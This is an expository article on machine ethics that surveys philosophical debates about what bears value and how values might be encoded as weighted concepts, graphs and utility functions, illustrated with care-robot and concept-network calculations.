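# Representing values as weighted concepts and relationships in machine ethics

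## Why machine ethics needs a structure for values

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave toward people and other machines, and of how to build machines that behave that way. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a field dominated by logic-based methods, in which researchers have tried to turn ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantian duty ethics, into programs. A neighbouring field, value alignment, aims to make AI systems behave in line with human values and relies less on moral philosophy. The two overlap, since a machine that acted on human values would count as a moral agent by the standards of machine ethics.

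Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics has a coherent subject. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), weak versions of the idea attribute an ethics to machines that would not normally qualify, for instance because they cannot reflect, while strong versions concern artificial moral agents, which may not exist yet. Even if the doubt is justified, the engineering problem remains. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, even a very simple machine can help or harm people, and its designers have reason to want it to help more and harm less.

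Machine ethics requires designers to put values into a form that a computer can work with. One family of proposals assigns numbers representing worth to concepts, properties or relations, links them in a graph, and computes a judgement from the whole graph. How well this works depends partly on engineering and partly on what the basic structure of moral value is, which remains an unsettled question in philosophy.

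### Values and what has them

A value is something that people consider good or important, such as fairness or health, and that guides their choices and judgements. Knoks and Slavkovik consider the word ambiguous and overused in writing on AI. They suggest tying it to the evaluative terms (good, bad, better than, worse than) and keeping these separate from the deontic terms (right, wrong, obligatory, forbidden). Good and bad come in degrees and leave room for a neutral middle, but right and wrong do neither, so numbers suit the evaluative terms better. A machine that has computed how good each option is therefore still needs a rule for deciding from those scores what it may do.

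The value bearer is the thing, property, fact or relation that has the value. Everyday speech rarely makes clear which one is meant. "Health is good" could be about a property that bodies have, or about the fact that a particular person is well.

Philosophers also separate intrinsic value, which something has for its own sake, from instrumental value, which it has as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* introduces the idea with a chain of questions. Why is it good to help people in need? Because it is good that their needs are met. Why is that good? Perhaps because it brings them pleasure. Sooner or later the only answer left is that it just is good, and whatever stands at that point has value that it does not borrow from anything further along. (The encyclopedia's contrast term, "extrinsic", is wider than "instrumental", since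 a thing can owe its value to something else without being a means to it.)

People want medicine for the sake of health, so a designer who gives each a number and adds the two counts one good twice. Health is a harder case, because it may be good in itself or only good *for* the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a villain whose good health is clearly in his own interest but, one might insist, a bad thing. A single number for "health" does not distinguish these views.

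Almost all philosophers agree that anything that has value has it because of features we can describe without evaluative words. This is encouraging for engineers, because a robot has no sensor for goodness but can detect whether someone has swallowed a pill.

### Ontologies, graphs, weights and utility functions

Work on values in machines uses "ontology" in three senses. In philosophy, it is the study of what exists. In computing, it is a formal list of kinds of things and their relations, such as "a nurse is a kind of carer" and "carers look after patients". For an agent, which is any system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, it is the set of concepts the agent uses to model the world. Designers can assign a number to privacy in an agent only if its ontology includes that concept.

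In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). In a concept network, the nodes are concepts and the edges are relations between them, so an edge labelled "promotes" might run from "medicine" to "health". A weight is a number for how much a value, property or reason counts. Philosophers use a similar idea when they discuss reasons for acting. The fact that people are dying for want of a doctor is a reason to donate to Doctors Without Borders, but the fact that the doctors have brown eyes is not. Knoks and Slavkovik report near-universal agreement that one reason can favour an action more strongly than another. Agreeing that reasons differ in strength does not commit anyone to treating those strengths as numbers or adding them up.

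A utility function gives every state of the world one number for how good it is, without needing a graph or named values. Economists usually derive it from preferences. If a person can compare any two options and the comparisons never run in a circle, then a utility function can always give the preferred option the higher number, at least when the number of options is finite. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if the person's preferences also satisfy certain axioms about gambles, the person chooses as if maximising the average, or expected, value of a utility function.

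AI researchers often work in the other direction, from choices back to numbers. The most common model for this, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

U is the utility function, E is the expected value, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows without limit they become perfect. A learning program observes people's choices and searches for the U that makes those choices most probable.

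### What a record of choices leaves out

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that something essential is lost if a machine learns preferences instead of values, because a preference in the economist's sense determines which option a person chooses but contains nothing about their reasons for choosing it.

Sotala's main example comes from the history of property law. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the land and all the space above it. Under that rule, owners could have forbidden aircraft to cross their land, and any long flight would have exposed its operator to countless trespass suits. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in 1946. As an intuitive explanation, he suggests that the narrower concept of ownership took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A machine that had recorded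 only the preference "ownership should extend upwards indefinitely" could not have reached this judgement. It would have needed to know why people wanted to own land, perhaps to farm and live undisturbed, to work out that aircraft far overhead interfere very little with those purposes.

Sotala lists other, similar gaps. An addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. In one experiment, three-year-olds often pointed at the fuller of two trays of treats, even though they knew they would receive the other one. A program that inferred their preferences from their behaviour would conclude that they liked having fewer treats. Preferences also change, and a black box does not explain how. To address these gaps, Sotala defines values as concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling through past rewards.

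Defenders of utility functions can reasonably reply that a utility function is not limited to the choices a person has already made. If it covers complete states of the world, including those with aircraft, it can encode any consistent ranking, such as one in which owners keep the air near the ground and give up the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize preference-based alignment, accept the underlying mathematical result that any ordering obeying the rationality axioms has a utility function.

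The reply is correct about what a utility function can represent, but the airspace problem concerns where the ranking comes from. The theorem assumes a complete ranking and turns it into numbers, and a landowner of 1850 had no ranking of flight paths. Two utility functions can match every choice that owner ever made and still rank flight paths differently, so those choices give no basis for picking one function over the other. The ambiguity can be severe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias toward simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people try to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. We need something besides the choices to extend a person's values to new cases, and the reasons behind the choices are an obvious candidate.

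*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment on language models. Each model saw between 5 and 40 examples of one user's choices, in which a moral value was always paired with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that pursued justice and wrote informally. The test question then swapped the pairing, and the model had to predict whether the user would choose by value or by style. Across nine models, predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More examples made no difference, and an explicit instruction to go by the value raised the figure only to 33%.

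Those models all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. The models also made no logical error, since value and style predicted the earlier choices equally well. The more lasting finding is that the models had trouble inferring a value from choices alone, but matched options to values with high accuracy when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which values the options stood for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a similar loss across institutions, where a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics for a recommender system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market.

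A weighted network of values that adds everything up ends with one number per option, so it is a utility function whose intermediate steps can be inspected. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a single scale leaves no room for values that people cannot measure against each other, and this objection also applies to the network's final sum. Compared with other utility functions, the network may offer a basis for extending old judgements to new cases and a way to find out which value produced a given result.

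### How alignment researchers treat values

Most research on value alignment has left this structure out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Google Research, examined how 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 treated values. It found that 79% of them neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, and principles served as the basis in 9%. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%. Although few of the papers defined values, 90% treated them as measurable. The review also found that 91% did not identify whose values they meant.

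This is partly due to how the reviewers chose their sample. They began with four heavily cited papers, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and then added papers that cite those four. Such a sample was bound to contain a lot of preference learning, and we can learn little from it about the older, logic-based work in machine ethics.

The annotations also vary in reliability. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 85% of the time on whether it relied on preferences or principles and 84% on whether it maximised utility, but only 75% on whether it defined value. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, so the reported 53% for "fixed" deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. The exact percentages do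 not affect the broad finding that explicit accounts of value are rare in this literature and that preferences are the usual substitute.

### A care robot with two values

A robot in an old person's home reminds its owner to take her medicine, and she refuses. Should it remind her again? UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* describes a version of this case by the philosopher Susan Anderson and her collaborator Michael Anderson, in which the robot balances the benefit of the medicine, the harm of going without it and the patient's right to decide for herself. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot that scores each action for wellbeing and autonomy and can report the missed dose to a care worker, log it, or remind the resident again.

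A simpler version, with illustrative numbers, has two values and two options. Health has a weight of 0.8 and autonomy 0.6, and each option has a score between −1 and +1 on each value.

| Option | Health (weight 0.8) | Autonomy (weight 0.6) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind again | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 |
| Stay silent | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 |

Reminding has the higher total, so the robot gives the reminder. This is an additive model, in which the value of a whole is the weighted sum of the values of its parts. It is also a small graph, with two nodes for actions, two for values, and four edges that carry the scores.

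The arithmetic is simple, but almost all of its inputs are open to dispute, including what each score applies to. The +0.5 for health might apply to the patient's later condition, in which case it should be lower if she is likely to ignore the reminder. If it applies to the act of reminding her, as a form of care, her likely response makes no difference.

The robot's choice also depends on the sizes of the scores. If the autonomy scores are multiplied by 1.5, to −0.75 and +0.75, the options keep the same order on autonomy, but reminding now totals −0.05 and silence +0.05, so the robot keeps quiet. Knowing which option is better on each value is therefore not enough. The gaps between scores must also be meaningful on a scale that health and autonomy share.

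Adding the weighted scores needs to be justified. Suppose the robot could force the patient to take the pill, which scores +1 on health and −1 on autonomy. The weighted total is +0.2, twice the total for a reminder, so the model selects force. Ramanayake and Nallur, who treat physical restraint as the worst violation of autonomy, use the importance of each value to set thresholds instead of adding scores.

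Finally, somebody has to choose the numbers. For the simulated robot, Ramanayake and Nallur filled a database of example cases with the opinions of one elder-care practitioner who had more than ten years of experience. The patient might disagree. If she set health to 0.5 and left autonomy at 0.6, the robot, using the same table, would leave her alone.

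## What carries value: things, properties, facts or relations

The +0.5 that the care robot stored for health could apply to the patient's later condition or to the act of reminding her. Philosophers have argued over this kind of ambiguity since 1903, when G. E. Moore published *Principia Ethica* and put intrinsic value at the centre of ethics. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, complains that Moore never identified what sort of entity has intrinsic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore at various times attributed intrinsic value to objects such as books, to people's awareness of objects, to the existence of objects and to whole types of object.

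A designer has to be more definite. A program looks up each number under some key, and somebody has to choose the keys. Each philosophical answer leads to a different choice (the numbers are illustrative):

| What has the value | Key for the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A thing or person | One object | Ann: 10 |
| A property | One property | being happy: 10 |
| A thing as one of a kind | An object and a kind | this hammer, as a hammer: 0.9 |
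| A relation to someone | A thing and a person | medicine, for Ann: 10 |
| A fact or state of affairs | A whole proposition | "Ann is happy": 10 |

AI researchers have mostly assigned value to whole propositions. *Evaluative Cognition*, a paper on how agents assess values, observes that work on planning in AI generally assumes that an agent can attach values to states of affairs. A utility function assigns values to complete states of the world. Many philosophers also conclude that propositions carry value, but they have had to defend this view against the alternatives.

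### Properties and propositions

The nodes in a concept network are mostly general concepts such as health, so properties seem the natural things to assign values to. The philosopher Panayot Butchvarov held that properties have intrinsic value, and lists of intrinsic goods seem to support him. William Frankena's list includes life, knowledge, beauty and friendship, which sound more like features of things than particular things.

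Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, gives two reasons against the view that properties themselves are good. First, perfect happiness is no comfort if nobody has it, so a property seems to have no worth apart from its instances. Second, it is better for Lucy and Linus both to be pleased than for only Lucy to be, although pleasure is the same property in either case. Tucker agrees with A. C. Ewing that properties are not themselves good but make the things that have them good.

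If a program stores only "being happy: 10", its total is 10 whether nobody is happy or a million people are. To get a sensible total, the program must look up who is happy and add 10 for each person. Designers can therefore still store numbers on properties, but each number is a rate, like a price per kilo, and the values themselves belong to the instances.

An instance of happiness, such as Ann's being happy, is what philosophers call a state of affairs, which is a thing's having some property or standing in some relation. Roderick Chisholm held that states of affairs have intrinsic value, while W. D. Ross held that only facts do. They disagree about states that never come about. For Chisholm, "everyone is happy" picks out a state that exists even though it does not obtain (is not the case). For Ross, there is no such fact, so there is nothing to have intrinsic value.

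Tucker sets out an objection that follows from Ross's position. If the state "everyone is happy" exists, and universal happiness would be good, then that state is already good, even in a world full of misery. The argument relies on Moore's assumption that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal features, since whether a state obtains is not one of them. Ralph Wedgwood, who defends Chisholm's side, points out that ethics has to compare outcomes that never happen. For example, we want to say that Chris's living in good health to 85 is better than his dying at 55, and Wedgwood thinks both states must exist for that comparison to be true. Tucker replies that we can compare the value each *would* have if it came about.

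Tucker also has an objection that does not depend on Moore's assumption. A state of affairs in Chisholm's sense resembles a description, and a description of a life can hardly be good in itself if the life is not. Some paintings are better than their subjects because the painter adds style and emotion, but a bare proposition adds nothing to what it describes.

This dispute matters less to a designer than the others do. A program holds only descriptions, and Tucker accepts that abstract states can *model* the goods that matter, so followers of Chisholm and Ross could share one table of propositions and their values. The table would need to mark which propositions are true, because a robot choosing between two actions has to look up outcomes that may never happen, while a report on how Ann is doing should add up only the values of true propositions.

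### Things and persons

People also seem to value particular objects for their own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value*, give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. Someone who idolises Diana ascribes value to the dress independently of its usefulness for feeling close to her. Similarly, a wilderness that no human has touched would keep its value for us even if we could never visit it.

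These examples depend on a distinction from Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996). Whether we value something as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its value comes from the thing itself or from outside it, though philosophers had often treated them as one. One of Korsgaard's examples is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people might choose partly for its own sake, but only because of the role frying pans play in their lives.

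If this is right, a program cannot give an object a fixed value. Monroe Beardsley imagined a rare stamp that loses its value when the Post Office prints a few hundred million more, although the stamp itself is unaltered. An object's value then depends on how many similar objects exist, so the program has to recompute it whenever that number changes.

Ross would avoid this by translating the value of the wilderness into the value of a fact, namely that a wilderness untouched by humans exists. The relation to humans is then part of the fact, and the object needs no number of its own. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that this reverses the order of explanation, because the existence of the wilderness is good only if the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that the translation picks out one definite fact. For the dress, the fact could be that it exists, that it continues to exist, or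 that nobody wilfully destroys it. The choice would affect how a machine behaves, since scoring the existence of wild places gives a program a reason to create more of them, while penalising their destruction gives it a reason only to leave them alone.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that translating the value of things into the value of facts appeals to philosophers who define value as what we ought to prefer or promote. A person who prefers an apple to an orange really prefers *eating* the apple, so preferences concern states. But what people love, respect, cherish or protect is often a thing or a person. If we should sometimes protect a valuable thing rather than promote it, there is less reason to translate the value of every thing into the value of a fact.

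Tucker's best argument that facts carry value is that we would count the same good twice if people had intrinsic value too. Suppose Linus is good because he is kind. Then it must also be good *that* Linus is kind. If both Linus and the fact have intrinsic value, one kindness produces two goods. Also, if the value of Lucy's pleasure belonged to her, her value as a person would rise and fall with her moods, which it should not.

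This is a strong reason not to add the two numbers. It is a weaker reason to deny that one of them exists, because a program could store both and add up only the numbers for facts. An obvious objection is that Tucker's position seems to deprive people of value. He answers that people have dignity, which does not come in amounts and which nobody has a duty to increase by making more people. A machine would represent this kind of dignity as a rule about how to treat someone and leave it out of the sum.

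### Good of a kind and good in a way

All of these answers assume that something can be simply good, rather than good as a thing of some kind. Peter Geach denies this in *Good and Evil* (1956), where he distinguishes two kinds of adjective. A red book is red and is a book. "Big flea" can't be split up this way, because a flea is an animal, so it would follow that a big flea is a big animal. Geach calls adjectives like "big" attributive because their meaning depends on the noun they modify, and he argues that "good" is always attributive.

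Geach's main evidence is a contrast between red cars and good cars. I might see that a distant object is red while a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, and together we know it is a red car. But nobody could find out that something is a good car by combining separate reports that it is good and that it is a car. Geach concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether an event is good, because the word "event" is too empty to supply a standard. On his view, Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, and there is no further question of whether it was a good event.

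Geach compared "good" with "the square of" rather than concluding that it is vague or merely a matter of taste. Each number has a definite square, even though we can't get every number's square by multiplying by the same number. In programming terms, goodness would be a function of two inputs, a thing and a kind, with one test for knives and another for stomachs.

Judith Jarvis Thomson widened the claim from kinds to ways of being good. Thomson (2009), in *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good*, starts from examples such as being good at dancing or carpentry. In Thomson's *Goodness and Advice*, the ways include being good for a particular person. She concludes there that the instruction to bring about the most good is meaningless, so people get no advice from a theory built on it. If she is right, the weighted sum in the last column is meaningless, though the robot's health score and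 autonomy score may each mean something.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies in defense of Moore. Michael Zimmerman argues that Geach's tests are less straightforward than they look. He also argues that intrinsic value is a specifically moral way of being good, so Moore's followers can accept Thomson's premise and still hold that there is intrinsic value. The evidence from language is still disputed. Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein revived Geach's case in 2015, and Poppy Mankowitz argued in 2024 that English has a moral sense of "good" that is not relative to any kind.

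Even if English has no plain use of "good", a designer can define the total as, for example, how strongly a carer should favour an option, and then check whether the arithmetic fits that definition. The criticism does apply to any scheme that labels its output "goodness" without defining the term.

### Good for someone

Korsgaard (2025) rejects plain goodness as a starting point for a different reason. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, she argues that everything good is good *for* some human being or animal, and that this relation explains all other goodness. Her argument begins with a hammer. A good hammer must be heavy enough to drive nails, which looks like a fact about hammers and nails. It must also be light enough for a person to swing accurately, which depends on the person's size and strength. Even the heavy flat head is useful only to a creature with arms and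 hands, not to a fish. So all the hammer's good features are good for its user.

The number then belongs to a pair made up of a thing and a person. "Medicine: 10" becomes "medicine, for Ann: 10", and anyone else who might take the medicine has a separate entry. This handles the case of the healthy villain from the previous section, whose health is good for him regardless of what others think of it.

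Something can be good for a person without being worth promoting. Korsgaard gives the example of an aspiring assassin. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for him, but nobody has to help him acquire them. She calls an end "just-plain-good" only if people judge it worth pursuing and can pursue it through a right action. A program built on her view would therefore need separate entries for how good something is for a person and whether to pursue it.

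Korsgaard controversially concludes that there are no impersonal goods and that adding up goods makes no sense. Her premise suggests why. Relief from pain may be good for Ann and a quiet night good for Ben, but the sum of the two is good for nobody. A program could record values for each person but could not add them across people, so it would have no overall score for a spoken reminder at midnight that would help Ann and wake Ben. She also thinks that morality forbids helping one creature by making another worse off. This restricts the robot and may leave it with no permitted way to help Ann.

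The untouched wilderness is a possible counterexample, since its value does not seem to depend on any visitor. Korsgaard can answer that it is good for the animals that live there. A lifeless but beautiful landscape is harder for her to explain, and readers who think its existence would be good even if no one saw it will reject her premise. Abma's survey of this debate, *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, includes the possibility that both kinds of value exist. A designer who wanted to allow for that would need both sorts of key and a rule for combining them.

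### Hartman's formula and the good torturer

Robert S. Hartman tried to turn goodness of a kind into arithmetic. In his formal axiology ("axiology" is the theory of value), a thing is good if it has the properties contained in its concept. Edwards, in *Toward an Axiological Virtue Ethics*, calls this definition the Form of the Good. Each property counts equally, so if a concept contains n properties and a thing has k of them, then

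goodness = k / n

Suppose the concept of a chair contains a seat, a back, legs and the strength to hold a person. A chair that collapses under its user has three of these four properties and scores 0.75. This method is attractive to a computer scientist because an ontology already lists the properties of each kind of thing, so a program can calculate values without anyone entering weights.

Hartman also ranked three kinds of value, from lowest to highest. Systemic value applies to ideas and definitions, such as a geometric circle, which a thing either fits or does not. Extrinsic value applies to ordinary things that we compare with others of their class, and intrinsic value to things we regard as unique, especially persons. Edwards explains that richer things rank higher because they have more and better good-making properties. Hartman expressed the ranking in numbers, giving systemic concepts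 finitely many properties, extrinsic ones a countable infinity (as many as there are whole numbers), and persons a larger infinity (as many as there are points on a line).

The fraction k/n has a clear meaning only when n is finite. If a concept contains a countable infinity of properties, the formula cannot distinguish a perfect thing, which has all of them, from a defective one that has only every second one. Both have the same number of these properties, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

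The moral problem arises even with short lists. Suppose the concept of a torturer contains four properties: knowing how to cause pain, keeping the victim alive, being patient and never relenting. A man with all four scores 1, while a man who stops when the victim begs has three and scores 0.75. These scores correctly rank the two men as torturers, and the ranking matches ordinary speech. Geach points out that we can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him. But a machine that treated the score as moral worth would prefer the man who never relents.

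Hartman's followers can reply that the torturer is also a person. Edwards applies the definition of good to persons and derives a theory of moral virtue from it. By that standard the torturer presumably does badly, because he lacks compassion. This assumes that compassion is one of the properties in the concept of a person. If the concept describes what people are actually like, there is as much reason to include cruelty as kindness. If it includes compassion because people *ought* to have it, then whoever chose the properties made the moral judgement, and the formula is only used to count how many of them the torturer has.

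Weighting all properties equally makes the problem worse. Suppose the concept of a person contains ten good properties, including compassion, humour and patience. A torturer who lacks only compassion scores 0.9, while a kind man who lacks only humour and patience scores 0.8. Edwards's version, which considers the quality of properties as well as their number, could correct this, but only by bringing back the weights that the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

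Geach's own solution is to evaluate the act under a different kind, "human act". A good tennis stroke is not thereby a good human act, and neither is an efficient piece of torture. "Human act" is special among kinds because people can decline to play tennis but cannot avoid choosing how to act. Geach admits that it is much harder to say what makes a human act good than what makes a knife good, and he does not attempt it in that paper. Korsgaard's 1996 paper makes a related distinction between being good of its kind and being a good kind of thing, as friendship and health are. An ontology can supply the standard for a good torturer, but it needs a separate judgement about whether torturers are a good kind of thing to have.

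### One happiness, counted many times

Treating propositions as the bearers of value avoids the torturer problem, since a program can assign a large negative number to "a man is torturing someone". But if "Ann is happy" has value, then "Ann is happy and it is raining" seems to have value too, because it includes her happiness. Since these are different facts, a program that sums the value of all facts counts Ann's happiness twice.

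Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, gives an example. ("Final value" is his term for intrinsic value.) Let A be worth 10 units, let B and C be worth nothing, and let W be the whole situation made up of A, B and C. Apart from W itself, the parts of W are A, B, C, A-and-B, A-and-C, and B-and-C. Three of these contain A, and each is worth 10. Adding up the values of the parts gives W a value of 30, although the only good thing in it is worth 10.

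With n neutral facts alongside it, A appears in 2ⁿ − 1 parts of the whole, so adding ten neutral facts about the weather and the furniture turns 10 units into 10,230.

Real descriptions vary in length, so this can change how the options rank. It might be harmless if every situation contained the same number of facts, because each good would then grow by the same factor. Suppose one option would give Ann 20 units of happiness and its description includes two neutral facts, so it scores 60. Another would give her only 10 units, but its description includes five neutral facts, so it scores 310. The program picks the second option, which is worse, because its description is longer.

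Banning the word "and" from the stored facts does not solve the problem. Perrine describes George, who enjoys a beer after a hard day at work. George feels some pleasure, he feels some pleasure in his beer, and he feels a great deal of pleasure in his beer. None of these statements joins two facts together, and all three are different, but George has had only one pleasure. The value of the beer as a means goes wrong in the same way if the program credits it with three good consequences. (A network that scores both a general value and its subtypes risks a similar error.)

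### Choosing the basic bearers

Gilbert Harman drew attention to the problem in 1967 and suggested the remedy that most later writers adopted. Some facts have basic value, and every other valuable fact gets its value from them. To evaluate a whole situation w, the program adds up only the basic ones:

V(w) = Σ v(b), for every basic fact b that is true in w

If "Ann is happy" is basic, "Ann is happy and it is raining" still has value but is not counted in the sum. Harman did not say precisely which facts are basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also admitted that he could think of no way to show that adding up their values gives the value of everything else. *The Significance of Value Additivity* argues that whether values add up is significant only for certain ways of dividing wholes into parts.

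Warren Quinn proposed in 1974 that a basic proposition places a particular sentient individual at a particular point on a scale that matters, such as happiness, virtue or wisdom. In a database, each basic proposition would be a record containing only a name, a scale and a level. Perrine objects that Quinn never explains which scales matter. Quinn's account also allows all three statements about George's beer to be basic.

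Quinn also requires basic propositions to be logically simple, which may exclude some serious moral views. Ross and Fred Feldman considered the idea that a pleasure is worth more if the person deserves it. The natural way to represent that view is to join two facts, "Ben is pleased to degree 7" and "Ben deserves it". A program that stored pleasure and desert as separate entries, each with a fixed value, could not make the value of the pleasure depend on whether Ben deserves it.

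Feldman's account, published in 2000, is less strict about form. He holds that a basic state attributes a core valuable property or relation to something, includes all the essential information and leaves out everything extraneous. It also has a definite value that no surrounding whole can cancel. This last condition is his answer to Moore's principle that a whole can be worth more or less than its parts together, and it allows Feldman to calculate the value of a world by adding up the values of its basic states. Perrine objects that Feldman does not say what the information is essential for.

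Zimmerman defined a state as having basic value if it has value and no proper part of it does, a definition that a program could almost apply as it stands. It excludes "Ann is happy and it is raining", because that state has a valuable part. Perrine argues that the definition excludes too much. Suppose Tully acts kindly, from a stable character trait and with exactly as much benevolence as the act required. That precise state arguably contains a vaguer one, that Tully acted kindly with *some* benevolence, which also deserves approval. The precise state then has a valuable part and cannot be basic, although it includes the detail that determines how good Tully's conduct was. Zimmerman could answer that the vaguer state has no value of its own, but many people would find that hard to accept. Similarly, if a true belief is good and knowledge is better, knowledge has a valuable part, so it isn't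 basic and its extra value is never counted.

Under Perrine's own test, a piece of information belongs in the record if it changes which attitudes are appropriate. The record should include that George enjoyed his beer a great deal, because this makes it appropriate to be more pleased for him, but not that he drank it on a Tuesday, which makes no difference. The test works well in this case, but applying it requires us to know already which facts should affect our attitudes, and people with different moral views disagree about that. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, will leave out whether George deserved his pleasure, while someone who shares Ross's interest in desert will include it.

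Feldman saw this difficulty and declined to give a full definition because he thought it would commit him to a particular theory of what is good. A designer cannot stay neutral, since the program needs a list of basic facts before it can add up any values.

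## Worth spread over a network of concepts

A designer who follows Harman adds up only the basic facts, and must first decide which facts those are. In a series of 2015 blog posts, Sarah Constantin proposed a scheme that avoids this decision by letting any concept in an agent's ontology, general or specific, carry a value. The agent evaluates a situation by adding up the values of all the concepts that apply to it. Constantin describes her thoughts as "very speculative", but they are an unusually direct attempt to compute worth from a whole network of concepts.

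### Activation multiplied by value

Constantin describes two ways to build concepts. Generalization groups examples under a wider concept, such as dogs, snakes and fish under "animal". Composition combines concepts. A unicorn, for instance, is a horse with a horn on its forehead. Perceptions are at the bottom of the network, and some of them, such as pleasure and pain, are already value judgements. The agent has to construct its other values from simpler elements. To value taking an aspirin, for example, a person with a headache has to predict what the aspirin will do.

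To evaluate a situation, the agent first works out which concepts are active in it. Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, gives the example of standing a few yards from a lion, which activates "tan", "lion" and "danger". Concepts can become active through perception, logical inference, prediction or mere association. The evaluation is then a product of two lists:

f(N) · V = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ

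N stands for the concepts, or nodes. The list f(N) records how active each node is once the agent has made all its inferences, and V records how much the agent values each one. One of Constantin's examples is a swim in a cold outdoor pool. The water is unpleasant, but the swimmer approves of exercise. She also gives up time she could have spent hiking, and it might rain. With illustrative numbers:

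| Concept | Activation | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling cold | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Exercise | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| Missing a hike | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Getting rained on | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.7 |

The table simplifies her view that people value things in several ways at once, such as for pleasure, beauty or health. She also thinks some kinds of value do not apply to some concepts, as virtue does not apply to a coffee mug. Under her full proposal, each node would have several numbers, and the result would be a list. Reducing that list to one total requires a second set of weights, which an agent has only if it ranks its kinds of value by importance.

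Constantin calls this computation "teleological measurement", a term from Ayn Rand's *Introduction to Objectivist Epistemology*, and notes that the quantitative interpretation is her own. In the passage reproduced by the Ayn Rand Institute, Rand states that teleological measurement uses ordinal numbers (first, second, third), not cardinal ones, and that it grades actions as means to an end. As the care robot's scores showed, values that are only ranked cannot be meaningfully added, so Constantin's formula needs more information than Rand's ranking contains.

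### From one cat to other animals

An agent has direct experience of only a few of the things it has concepts for, so it has to infer most of the list V. Constantin treats the value of each node as uncertain and propagates evidence through the network. If someone really enjoys playing with a cat, that is evidence about how much she likes cats. How much she likes cats is evidence about how much she likes animals, which is evidence about how much she likes dogs.

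Suppose a person's liking for a particular cat is the sum of three independent parts: her attitude to animals in general, to cats in particular, and to this cat. At the start, each part follows the same bell curve, centred on 0. She then plays with the cat and enjoys it at +6. Because the three parts have the same distribution, the best estimate gives each of them 2. Her expected liking for animals in general rises from 0 to 2. For cats it rises to 4, because two of the three parts apply to every cat. For dogs it rises to 2, though she has never met one. If she later meets some dogs and dislikes them, the estimate for dogs will fall, and the estimates for animals and cats will fall by smaller amounts.

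Spreading worth across a network of concepts is a sensible way to forecast tastes, but it is less clear that moral worth spreads in the same way. Someone who admires a firefighter's courage has some reason to expect to admire courage elsewhere, but a burglar's courage may only make him more dangerous.

### Soup counted three times

Once the values are in place, the sum has a consequence that Constantin points out herself. Bringing soup to a sick friend is a kind of generosity, and generosity is a kind of virtue. If the act activates all three concepts and each is worth one point, it scores

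1 (bringing soup) + 1 (generosity) + 1 (virtue) = 3

This resembles the problem of counting Ann's happiness again in every larger fact that contains it, except that here the repetition occurs at each level of a hierarchy of kinds. Constantin considers the repetition an advantage, arguing that we ordinarily think better of things that remain good at a high level of generality. A prudent action is still a good idea when considered over many points in time, and a just one is still a good idea whoever does it to whom. Much of ethics is a search for this kind of invariance, which she represents by moving up the network.

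The problem is that an action's score depends on how many levels the designer's vocabulary contains. Suppose the agent can either bring soup to the sick friend or keep a promise to help another friend move house. Keeping the promise is worth 1.5 and also falls under "fidelity" and "virtue", at one point each, so it scores 3.5 and beats the soup, which scores 3. If the designer adds the concept "caring for the sick" between soup and generosity, also worth one point, the soup scores 4 and wins. The ranking changes because the designer has divided generosity more finely than fidelity, even though the sick friend's need and the force of the promise are the same as before.

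Constantin's defence does not cover this case. Whether an act stays good when the time or the people involved change depends on the act, and a designer could test it by varying those details. Counting the named concepts above the act is a poor substitute for that test. "Virtue" adds the same point to both options, so the choice depends on how many concepts happen to lie between "virtue" and each act. This example violates Constantin's own condition, in *Extension & Universality* (2015), that useful new concepts should leave the best decision unchanged.

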